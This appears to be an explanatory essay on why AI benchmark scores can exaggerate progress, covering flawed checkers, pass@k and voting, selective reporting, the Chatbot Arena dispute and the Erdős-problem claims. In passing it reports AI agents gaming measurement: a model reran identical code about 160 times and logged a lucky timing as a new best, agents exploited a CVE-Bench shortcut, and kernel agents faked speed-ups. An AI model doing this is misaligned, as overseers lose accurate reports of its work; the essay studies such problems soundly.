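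A less obvious weakness of SWE-bench Verified is that its tests don't cover everything the software projects' maintainers consider before accepting a change. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

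The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before and approved only 68% of them. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%. After the adjustment, the maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the models' changes that passed the tests, and the models' approval rates were on average 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores.

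Some of those rejections were for poor style rather than broken code. An ugly fix counts as a success if the claim is that a model can fix bugs, but it may not if the claim is that the model can do a maintainer's job. METR also points out that the models couldn't revise their work after feedback, as human programmers usually can. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so later models may do better.

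The step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks rather like the worked example at the start. The number of changes that passed the tests rose from 30 to 51 out of 95, but the maintainers also found more passing changes that had bugs or failed to fix the problem. Since fewer changes failed the tests, the tests must have accepted a larger share of the broken ones, so part of the gain was false. With the next model, Claude 4 Opus, the number that passed the tests rose again, to 60, but the number that the maintainers also accepted rose only slightly. Much of the improvement was on problems where the older model had failed the tests and the newer one passed them, with poor code quality as its only fault.

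METR found that approval rates rose about 10 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores. This is weak evidence that the scores exaggerated progress, because the difference was not significant at the 5% level and shrank to about 4 points when METR counted only models that had set records.

### A real jump on a flawed benchmark

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Some tests rejected working code, as had happened with SWE-bench Verified, and others accepted incomplete code.

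AI agents under human supervision counted 200 broken tasks in one of OpenAI's two detailed reviews, and software engineers counted 249 in the other. Between 66% and 73% of the benchmark's tasks therefore work, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. Those passes account for at least 8 points of its score on the lower count and at least 14 on the higher one.

Even so, these faults can't explain the whole rise. If the best model passed all 249 tasks that the engineers judged broken, the working tasks it passed still made up at least 46% of the benchmark. For the model that scored 23.3%, that share can't have been higher than 23.3%, even if it failed every broken task. Even on these assumptions, success on the working tasks nearly doubled. The audit may have missed some faults, though, and leaked solutions could also have raised the later score.

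### When the checker rejects right answers

Fixing a checker that rejects right answers, like the one in CORE-Bench, can look like progress in AI ability. Cybench is a set of cybersecurity challenges in which a model must break into a vulnerable system and find hidden text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the company found its version of the test had marked successful submissions as incorrect. Anthropic warned that its figures might not match those it published earlier.

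Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all ten attempts at each of the 35 challenges Anthropic used. If a reader compares that 100% with an older model's score from before the checker's repair, some of the difference will come from the repair. By the formula, a checker that rejects 10% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones gives a model with a true rate of 80% a score of 72%, so repairing the checker adds 8 points even though the model hasn't changed.

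Wrongful rejections can also build up as a test ages. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to real websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use. This made the benchmark underestimate one agent's success rate on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points.

It isn't always clear how common such errors are. METR had maintainers review 31 changes, covering 27 issues, that had failed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and found wrongful rejections on only one issue. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks are flawed, while OpenAI's audit implies 16%. METR's maintainers covered only three of the benchmark's twelve projects, and OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, so the two samples were likely to give different results.

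### How to measure a checker

The most direct method is to grade some answers by hand. The billing company has only 20 answers, so an engineer could read them all, preferably without knowing which model wrote each one or whether it passed the software tests. This would take much less effort than building a larger test, and it might change the result more.

For a larger test, the tester can grade a random sample of the accepted answers and another of the rejected ones. Suppose a model attempts 200 jobs and the checker accepts 110 of its answers, or 55%. An engineer reads 50 of the accepted answers and finds that only nine are right, then reads 20 of the rejected ones and finds none right. The estimated true rate is

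0.55 × 9/50 + 0.45 × 0/20 ≈ 10%.

The 95% interval for nine out of 50 is about 10% to 31%. If all the rejected answers really are wrong, the true rate is between 5% and 17%. That range is still imprecise, but it rules out anything close to 55%.

The tester needs to measure how often the checker accepts wrong answers separately for each model. Suppose a team finds that the checker accepts 20% of the old model's wrong answers and assumes the same rate for the new one. It would convert the new model's score of 55% into a true rate of (0.55 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 44%. Both models actually complete 10% of the jobs, so the correction would turn a false jump from 28% to 55% into a larger one, from 10% to 44%.

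Human graders also make mistakes. METR could adjust for these mistakes only because it had mixed changes that the projects had already accepted into the set being graded. OpenAI had five engineers review each suspect task and investigated their disagreements. A small team can at least have two people grade the same answers and report how often they agree.

If another AI model does the grading, Zhu and colleagues recommend measuring its accuracy, its consistency, and how often its verdicts match people's. Accuracy on a balanced set of right and wrong answers can be misleading. Sakana's researchers built AI graders to screen kernels before testing them on a chip, and the weakest was 73% accurate on a balanced set of 30. If such a grader wrongly accepted 27% of bad answers and wrongly rejected 27% of good ones, a model that was actually right 10% of the time would score about 32%, and more than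 three quarters of the accepted answers would be wrong.

Negative controls are answers that the checker should reject. The billing company could submit the original code with the bug still in it, a fix for a different bug, and a good fix with one error added. A checker that accepts any of these needs repair. A checker that rejects all of 30 independent controls could still accept up to about 10% of such answers, by the rule of three.

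The test's inputs must be able to expose errors. ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, returns zero for every negative number. If a checker tests a ReLU program only on negative numbers, it will accept a program that always returns zero.

A do-nothing baseline is even easier to set up. The tester runs an agent that returns an empty answer to every item and records its score, which would have exposed the problem in τ-bench immediately. Submitting a known correct solution to each item also helps. If one fails, the checker is rejecting right answers or the item is impossible.

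These controls can't replace reading the new model's own answers, because a capable model may make mistakes that the tester never thought to submit. Surprising patterns in the results are a good place to start reading. When Zhu and colleagues examined CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on websites, they noticed that agents consistently succeeded at one kind of attack. They found an unintended shortcut, and closing it lowered the agents' success rate by 10%.

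For some tasks, a tester can also calculate a limit on how good a real result can be. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* describes a check based on the shortest time a chip would physically need for a calculation. The check flags any kernel that appears to beat that limit by more than 10%, even if its output looks correct. In a second check, a language model reads the code for signs of cheating, because a fake speed-up can also stay within the physical limit.

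## How do extra attempts raise a score?

The billing company gave each model one try at each job. Suppose the old model has a 20% chance of completing each of the ten jobs on any one try, and the engineers run it again with five tries per job, counting a job as done if any try works. The average score rises from two to about 6.7, roughly the same jump that the engineer posted about, without any change to the model.

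If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds on 20% of attempts has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of at least one success in five independent attempts. At a 5% success rate, the chance is 56% in 16 attempts and 96% in 64.

### Estimating pass@k from a set of runs

A tester could make *k* attempts at each item and note whether any of them worked, but that yields a single yes or no per item and a noisy score. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, proposed a steadier method. The tester makes *n* attempts, where *n* is at least *k*, and counts the successes, *c*. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain at least one success:

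pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*.

Say a model completes a job once in 20 runs. A random group of 16 of those runs includes the successful one 80% of the time, so Chen and colleagues' estimator gives a pass@16 of 80%. Putting the measured rate of 5% straight into the first formula gives 56%, which looks more cautious, but this shortcut produces estimates that are too low on average. If the true rate is 5%, about 36% of such sets of 20 runs will contain no success, and both methods will give zero for them. Over many sets, Chen and colleagues' estimator averages 56%, the correct value, while the shortcut averages 44%.

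The estimator needs independent attempts at the same task, and an *n* that is reasonably large compared with *k*. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that set *n* to the number of test cases run on one piece of code. Ten test cases run on the same code still check only one attempt.

### Why hard items flatten the curve

The first formula describes one item. A whole test's pass@k is the average of its items' pass@k values, and using the test's average success rate in the formula overestimates it whenever some items are harder than others. Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and published its success rate on each of three problems. The table shows what the formula implies for each.

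| Problem | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium | 17% | 84% | 100% |
| Hard | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| Average of the three | 36% | 63% | 80% |
| Formula applied to the 36% average | 36% | 99% | 100% |

On the full benchmark, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. If every problem had been equally hard for it, it would have solved practically all of them with 100 attempts.

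Some items stay unsolved even after many attempts. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reports a test of GPT-5 on ten mathematics problems it had failed in every earlier run. GPT-5 solved none of them in 100 more attempts at each, which brought the total to 132 attempts per problem.

This makes it hard to correct someone else's score for extra attempts. If the billing company's old model always completes the same two jobs and never the other eight, it will still score two with five tries. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, and eight in at least one of them. If all 48 problems had been equally hard, the expected total would have been about 11. To work out how much of a jump comes from extra attempts, a reader needs either the results for each item or a rerun of the old model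 with as many attempts as the new one had.

### Four ways to use a larger budget

Under pass@k, a model gets *k* attempts at each item, and the item counts as solved if any attempt is right. Evaluators identify the right attempts with an answer key or software tests, which a person using the model may not have.

A majority vote, often written cons@k for "consensus", submits the most common answer from k runs, so choosing an answer doesn't require an answer key. Suppose the right answer appears in 40% of runs and the wrong answers are all different. A vote among 64 runs will almost always choose the right one, so an item that the model usually fails counts as solved. But if one wrong answer appears in 50% of runs, the vote will be right only about 20% of the time, compared with 40% for a single try. Voting also requires answers that are easy to match, such as numbers, so it doesn't suit most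 code or prose.

In best-of-k, a checker or ranking picks one attempt without seeing the answer key, and the tester grades only that one. The score therefore depends on both the model and the selector. Chen and colleagues reported all three kinds of score for an improved version of Codex. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts, it solved 44.5% when the tester graded only the attempt the model was most confident in, and 77.5% when any success counted. Extra attempts seemed to add about 40 percentage points, but a user without software tests to identify a correct attempt could have gained only about seven.

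The last way is to allow a longer single attempt, with more tokens or time. This measures how well a model uses extra work before it answers. The attempt can include retries that the score doesn't show, since a model that can run code may try ten approaches and submit one. Two pass@1 scores can therefore come from very different amounts of computing.

### o3 and Grok 3

In December 2024, OpenAI let the ARC Prize Foundation test a preview of its reasoning model o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results at two budgets for 100 puzzles that ARC Prize keeps private to check that a model hasn't just learned the published ones. With six samples per puzzle, at an estimated cost of $26, the preview scored 75.7%. With 1,024 samples, at $4,560 per puzzle, it scored 87.5%. Using 172 times as much computing added about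 12 points, or about 1.6 points for each doubling.

ARC Prize called this a "step-function increase in AI capabilities", because GPT-4o had scored 5%. More attempts can't explain the six-attempt result, because a model that averages 5% per attempt can reach at most 26% in six independent attempts, however the difficulty is spread across the puzzles. With 1,024 attempts, that limit is nearly 100%, so the lower score is better evidence of a jump. But OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

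The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). At the high setting, it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize kept that figure off its leaderboard because too many answers were missing, and warned that it probably overstated the model's ability because easier puzzles tended to finish first. Counting the missing answers as wrong would have given a score of about 30%.

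OpenAI said that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, tuned for chat and not trained directly on ARC-AGI, and that it didn't offer the preview's level of computing. The drop from 76% to 53% therefore can't show how much the computing budget contributed. The released model still scored more than ten times as high as GPT-4o, but people who used it did not get the model behind the headline figure of 87.5%.

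ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in November 2026 and at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, where the released o3 had scored below 3%.

o3's score on FrontierMath fell even further. OpenAI announced 25.2% in December 2024, as SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. In April 2025 Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, published its own result for the released model. It was about 10%, and Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, presented the discrepancy as a reason to examine AI benchmarks closely. However, BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* notes that OpenAI's December results had included a lower figure that matched Epoch's.

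Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, more computing per problem, or a different set of problems (180 instead of 290). The change of model is a fourth possible reason. Chance isn't a plausible explanation, since 15 points is about four standard errors for tests of those sizes. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each reason contributed without runs that change one thing at a time.

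Epoch has since changed the test twice. In November 2025 it gave models ten times as many tokens, because they were increasingly running out, and reran the test on only a selection of recent, high-performing models. In June 2026 it released a new version that, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A chart that puts o3's 10% beside a current score would therefore compare results from different token budgets and different versions of the test. It would still correctly show that scores have risen, given GPT-6 Astra's 98% on the hardest tier.

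The Grok 3 dispute of February 2025 was about voting. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) announced a score of 93.3% on AIME 2025, a mathematics exam, "with our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* sets out the figures behind the complaint:

| Model | One attempt | Majority of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
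| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| OpenAI's o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | not in the comparison |

Grok 3 scored 6.7 points above o3-mini's single-attempt score when its answers were chosen by majority vote, but 9.3 points below it when both models had one attempt. The vote also reversed the order of xAI's own two models. The 6.7-point lead was small, since it equals two questions on a 30-question exam, and two runs of the same model will often differ by that much.

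xAI had named its method in the announcement, so the fault was in the comparison. Igor Babushkin of xAI replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts of its own models. The blog Kowatek carries an account of the argument, including a chart by an outsider that showed nearly every model's score under the same 64-run vote. That was the right repair, although the researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that the computing cost behind each score was still unknown. The exam can no longer separate the leading models: LLM Reference's *AIME 2025* lists scores of around 97% for several models from 2026.

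### Budgets still differ between tests

Laboratories haven't settled on one attempt budget since then. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathers results from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, and its appendix lists each one's rule for counting success. The table shows four of these benchmarks, with the scores two imaginary models would get if every item were equally hard.

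| Test | Counting rule | Model that succeeds in 5% of attempts | Model that succeeds in 20% of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (UK AI Security Institute) | pass@1 | 5% | 20% |
| SCONE-Bench, attacks on smart contracts (Anthropic) | pass@8 | 34% | 83% |
| Hacking challenges (OpenAI) | pass@12 | 46% | 93% |
| Attacks on simulated networks (OpenAI) | pass@16 | 56% | 97% |

Under the third rule, OpenAI makes 16 attempts at each challenge and reports pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts". If it picks the best 12 separately for each challenge, any success among the 16 will be in the set, so the result is the same as pass@16. Chen and colleagues' estimator would instead average over all groups of 12, giving 75% for a challenge with one success in 16.

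This doesn't necessarily distort Epoch's index, because the index compares models within each benchmark before combining the results. But comparing a 56% from one row with a 5% from another is a misleading way to measure progress. Allowing many attempts can also hide progress. If a model's success rate per attempt doubles from 20% to 40%, its pass@16 rises only from 97% to almost 100%.

### When repeated attempts are the right measure

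There is still a good case for pass@k. Chen and colleagues argued that programmers work by trying things and fixing bugs, and that generating many programs and keeping one that passes its tests roughly imitates this. If a proof-checking program can accept or reject each attempt, 63 failed proofs use up only computing time, and a valid proof on the 64th attempt is as good as one on the first.

Extra attempts matter even more for misuse, because an attacker needs only one success. A model that succeeds in 0.5% of attempts at breaking into a system would look harmless on most small tests, yet in a thousand independent attempts it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. A safety test with one try per item would badly understate what a determined attacker could do with the model.

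The general problem is *under-elicitation*, where the test setup fails to bring out what a model can do. FrontierMath's old token limit was one example. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a more striking one. Astra scored 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, in a standard harness that lets the model carry forward notes. It scored 99.9% for $19,000, at a lower reasoning setting, in a harness that preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. A tester with only the first harness would have missed more than a third of the score, and a bigger budget alone might not have recovered it. Under-elicitation can also create a false jump if the tester works harder to bring out the new model's abilities than anyone did with the old one.

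### What an imperfect checker does to retries

All of this depends on being able to tell when an attempt has succeeded. In the earlier example, a model was right 10% of the time, and the checker accepted every right answer and 20% of the wrong ones, for a measured score of 28%. If the model can keep trying until the checker accepts an answer, for up to 16 attempts, the measured score rises to 1 − 0.72¹⁶, or 99.5%. But only 0.10/0.28, or 36%, of the accepted answers are right, and more attempts don't change that share. GPT-4's perfect score on the MIT questions came from a similar loop.

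Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this limit with real models in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They generated at least 200 programs per model for each HumanEval problem, used the benchmark's original software tests as the checker, and then ran the accepted programs through a much larger set of tests. Weaker models had a higher share of accepted programs that were wrong. For some of them, the share was so high that even unlimited retries couldn't match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o.

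On real problems, the share of accepted answers that were wrong also grew with the number of attempts. Models solve the easy problems in the first few tries, so later tries go to hard problems, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues then calculated the best number of attempts under different penalties for wrong programs. When the penalty was four times the value of a right program, the best number was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computing was free. With a large enough penalty, it was zero. With a small penalty, it was much higher for some models, and the researchers couldn't explain why the models differed.

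The problems were short coding tasks and the models dated from 2024 or before, so the exact numbers won't apply to current systems. The ceiling still will, because it follows from the arithmetic whenever a checker accepts some wrong answers. Stroebl and colleagues also note that they could see the problem only because they had a second, stricter set of tests. The billing company has only one set. If it lets a model retry until those tests pass and then reports the share that passed, the score will keep rising as it allows more attempts, and the company won't know how many of the fixes work.

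Pass@k is a sound measure of ability for formal proofs and for break-ins that a program can confirm. For software that only has to pass a few tests, it's an upper limit on the success rate a user would get.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

A fair comparison gives both models the same items, checker and number of attempts, and uses the same rules for turning attempts into a score and for counting unfinished attempts. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* treats missing answers as wrong, so a model can't raise its score by answering only the easy items.

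An equal amount of computing is harder to define. One option is to give each system the same budget. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a benchmark of 68 research problems that gives each AI system $300 per problem by default. This suits someone deciding what to buy. But if a new model costs a fifth as much per attempt, the same money buys five attempts instead of one, and some of the gain will come from the lower price. Holding the number and length of attempts equal is a better way to test whether the model itself is more capable.

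Identical settings aren't always fair either. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models did best with little randomness when it had one attempt and with much more when it had 100, since varied attempts are more likely to include a right one. A harness designed around one company's models may also handicap another's. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, accepts different general-purpose settings for different companies "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". He concedes that they raise "a potential parity issue", and he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark itself. That seems a sensible compromise, provided that the older model's settings are chosen with the same care.

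Comparing two models is most informative when both are tested with several different numbers of attempts. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% of the hardest problems in a single run, and that the standard GPT-5.4 also reached 38% when a problem counted as solved if any of ten runs succeeded. An announcement based only on single runs could have suggested that the Pro version solved problems the standard version could not. The ten-run figure suggests that much of Pro's advantage was in reliably solving problems that the standard version could solve occasionally.

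The billing company could make the same comparison with 100 runs, five for each model on each job. If the old model completes seven jobs within five tries and the new one completes seven on its first try, the new model saves the engineers a lot of retrying and checking, but the old one could already do the work.

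## How does choosing what to show create a jump?

Retries let a tester keep the best answer to each item. A tester can also choose among whole results after seeing them. The billing company's engineers might write ten versions of the instructions for their new model, run the test once with each, and publish the highest score. Even if all ten versions are equally good, that score will probably be higher than the model would average over many runs. The same thing happens when someone looks at how the model did before choosing the items in a test, the benchmarks in an announcement or the outputs in a demonstration.

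### The best of ten equal variants

Suppose the engineers expand their test to 30 jobs and try ten versions of the instructions, and the model has a 50% chance of completing each job with any version. Each score has a standard error of 9.1 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the best score averages 50 + 1.54 × 9.1, or about 64%. In about 40% of such searches, the model will complete 20 or more jobs with at least one version.

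The table shows the average excess for other numbers of variants and a larger test, again with a true rate of 50%.

| Equal variants tried | Excess of the best score, 30 items | Excess, 300 items |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 points | 2 points |
| 5 | 11 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 14 points | 4 points |
| 50 | 21 points | 6 points |

These figures assume that each variant's luck is independent. In practice, the variants usually attempt the same jobs, and some jobs are easy or impossible for all of them, so scores vary less by chance. If the jobs' success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the excess for ten variants on 30 jobs falls from 14 points to about 11.

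In practice, versions also differ in their true success rates, so part of the winner's lead may be genuine. If the ten versions' true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the best scorer will lead the average version by about 16 points, of which only about 4 are real. The engineers can keep those 4 points and remove the other 12 by choosing the instructions on one set of jobs and measuring the score on another.

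AI agents sometimes pick lucky results too. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a session in which a user asked the model to make a program faster. After finishing, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly reruns of identical code. It recorded a lucky time of 7.473 microseconds as a new best, 1.4% below the stable median of about 7.58 in its own notes.

Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024), in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, list 44 ways in which reported results can mislead. They call picking the best instructions afterwards "prompt hacking" and picking the best evaluation software "harness hacking". A "golden seed" is a random seed kept because it was the luckiest of many. They think prompt hacking can plausibly happen by accident, and they make clear that their list doesn't estimate how often any of these problems occur.

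### Tests made from an old model's failures

When a team builds a test only from tasks its current model failed, that model's recorded score is zero because of how the tasks were chosen, and some of those failures were bad luck.

A team might start with a pool of jobs on which the old model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, then keep 30 that it failed on its only try. If the team runs the old model on those 30 again, it will complete about ten. A new model with the same chance of success on each job will also complete about ten. If the team compares the new model's ten with the old model's recorded zero, it will see a sudden jump in ability even though the two models are equally good.

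Rerunning the old model removes that error but not all of the bias. The team chose jobs the old model is weak at, and a new model may be equally good overall but have different weaknesses. If the two models' weaknesses are unrelated, the new one will complete about 15 of the 30 jobs and the old one about 10. To avoid this bias, the team has to choose the jobs without looking at either model's results.

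If an old model and a new one each have a 50% chance of completing each of 30 jobs, the new model will complete, on average, seven or eight jobs that the old one fails, which is enough to fill a page of examples. Leech and colleagues use the term "subset hacking" for a more deliberate version of this selection, in which testers keep changing the subset of a benchmark until their model wins.

### Twenty-seven private versions

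The best-documented dispute about selecting model versions concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operators turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. A model rated 50 points above another should win about 57% of their contests, excluding ties.

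In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies tested many versions in private and published only the score they preferred. Between January and March 2025, they traced 27 private versions to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and ten to Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for vision models, for a total of 43. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

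In their simulation, choosing the best of 20 versions added about 50 points, although a summary box in the paper still gives about 100 points for the best of ten. In a real test, they entered the same Cohere model twice under different names, and it received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

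LMArena objected to both the simulation and the interpretation of the real test. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it estimated the bias at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and argued that the bias fades as new users vote. It also pointed out that the identical models' ratings had overlapping margins of error. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation confuses picking a version that got lucky with picking one that voters really do prefer. LMArena regards helping companies do the latter as part of a benchmark's purpose.

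The operators are probably right about the size of the gain from luck. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical versions should be rated about 14 points too high, close to their figure. For the best of 20 versions to gain 50 points, the ratings would need a standard deviation of about 27 points. Most of a gain that large would have to come from real differences between versions or from ratings based on far fewer votes.

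But choosing a version that voters prefer can still mislead people about the model they will get. According to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick shot up to second place on the leaderboard in April 2025, and users couldn't understand why. The leaderboard version was apparently "optimized for conversationality" and slightly different from the one the public had.

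Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit how many versions a company can test at once. LMArena planned a milder change. If a company tests more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena will mark the chosen version's rating as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes after release. Those votes should remove most of the luck from the rating. A start-up with a 30-item test gets no new votes to correct its score, so its excess of 11 to 14 points stays unless someone writes new items.

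### Which benchmarks appear in the announcement

A developer announcing a model may have dozens of benchmark results to choose from. If the new model is only as good as its rival and has an even chance of winning each benchmark, it will win at least three out of ten about 95% of the time, so the developer can almost always show a chart of three wins.

In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, Chan gave examples from 2024. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o did worse on the other four, but had no evidence that it did. OpenAI also listed GPT-4o's MMLU score with step-by-step reasoning, 88.7%, beside rivals' scores without it. Under the same conditions as its rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2%.

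Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with GPT-4's original scores from a year earlier. By then, OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo, which scored higher than Opus on more than half of the benchmarks with scores for both models. Chan still thought Claude 3 was slightly better in practice. He observed that claims about a particular score are almost always correct, and that headlines about overall superiority mislead more often.

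Combining many benchmarks into a capability index makes it harder to report only the favorable results, but someone still has to choose the benchmarks. Anthropic calculated an index for Claude Mythos Preview from hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, because a different reasonable set could make the model look stronger or weaker.

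### Ten Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand open questions in his papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website and labels each one open or solved. At the end of October 2025, the site listed 685 of 1,105 problems as open.

That month, OpenAI staff posted about using GPT-5 on the list. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that the model had identified ten problems that were "listed as open" and had made partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Marcus's *Erdosgate* recounts that Sébastien Bubeck, also of OpenAI, made a similar claim in a post that about 100,000 people viewed.

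Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, and "open" on Bloom's site only meant that he didn't know of a solution. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied "This is embarrassing." Nusca reports in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025) that Weil's post was deleted and that OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised. Bubeck deleted his post the next day and later said he had been excited about searching the literature. A month later, a chapter by Mehtaab Sawhney and Sellke in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) listed the ten problems as ones for which the model had located published solutions.

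The ten results were real, and Bloom himself called the model's ability to search the literature useful and impressive. The mistake was to treat a label on a website as proof that nobody had solved a problem. Readers also didn't know how many problems GPT-5 had found nothing on.

AI solved an open Erdős problem within three months of Bloom's correction, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the correction that AI couldn't. At Christmas, two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, thought they had solved an open problem, Problem 333, until another user found that Erdős had settled it in 1977. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how the pair then used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728 by 4 January 2026. This time nobody could find an earlier proof.

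Much bigger results followed. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs of points in a set on the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians checked the proof. In August the company released results on ten more open problems, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that all ten came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step.

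In September, Bloom wrote that AI's solutions to the unit distance problem and two other famous Erdős problems were "a watershed moment". The comment appears in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), the paper behind the benchmark of 68 open problems. The paper also discusses a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." A list of successes omits the number of attempts, so it can show that AI can solve some problems, but not how often it succeeds or whether its ability has suddenly jumped.

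A count of solved problems can be hard to interpret even when the total is reported. Early in 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind used AI on 700 problems that Bloom's site labelled open, and reported 13 as "addressed". *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts five of these as apparently new solutions and eight as old ones found in the literature, while Quanta Magazine counts four and nine. Nobody had checked that all 700 really were open, so neither 13 in 700 nor 5 in 700 is a success rate on open problems. Another DeepMind team announced that it had resolved nine of 353. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, those nine formal statements came from seven problems, and the team unambiguously resolved four of the seven.

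Adamczewski and Bloom fixed their list of problems in advance, gave every model the same budget, and reported all the results. GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, or about two problems, and the other four models solved none. This low score is consistent with the earlier successes, because Bloom picked the hardest and most interesting problems still open in August 2026, after AI had already solved some famous ones, and the models had to write their proofs in Lean on a limited budget. The 3% is a success rate for these problems under these conditions, and researchers can test later models on the same list.

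### A pelican on a bicycle

When a new model comes out, Simon Willison asks it to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, a format that describes pictures in text. The results often spread widely online. Willison calls the test "deeply unscientific", and one drawing per model can't show much about progress. Even if the new model is no better than the old one, its pelican will look better about half the time.

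The pelican prompt has an advantage over most viral demonstrations. Willison chose it years ago, so the latest model's success can't have influenced the choice. But because the prompt is now famous, developers could train their models to do well on it. Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, argued that they would get caught, because he would immediately try other animals on other vehicles.

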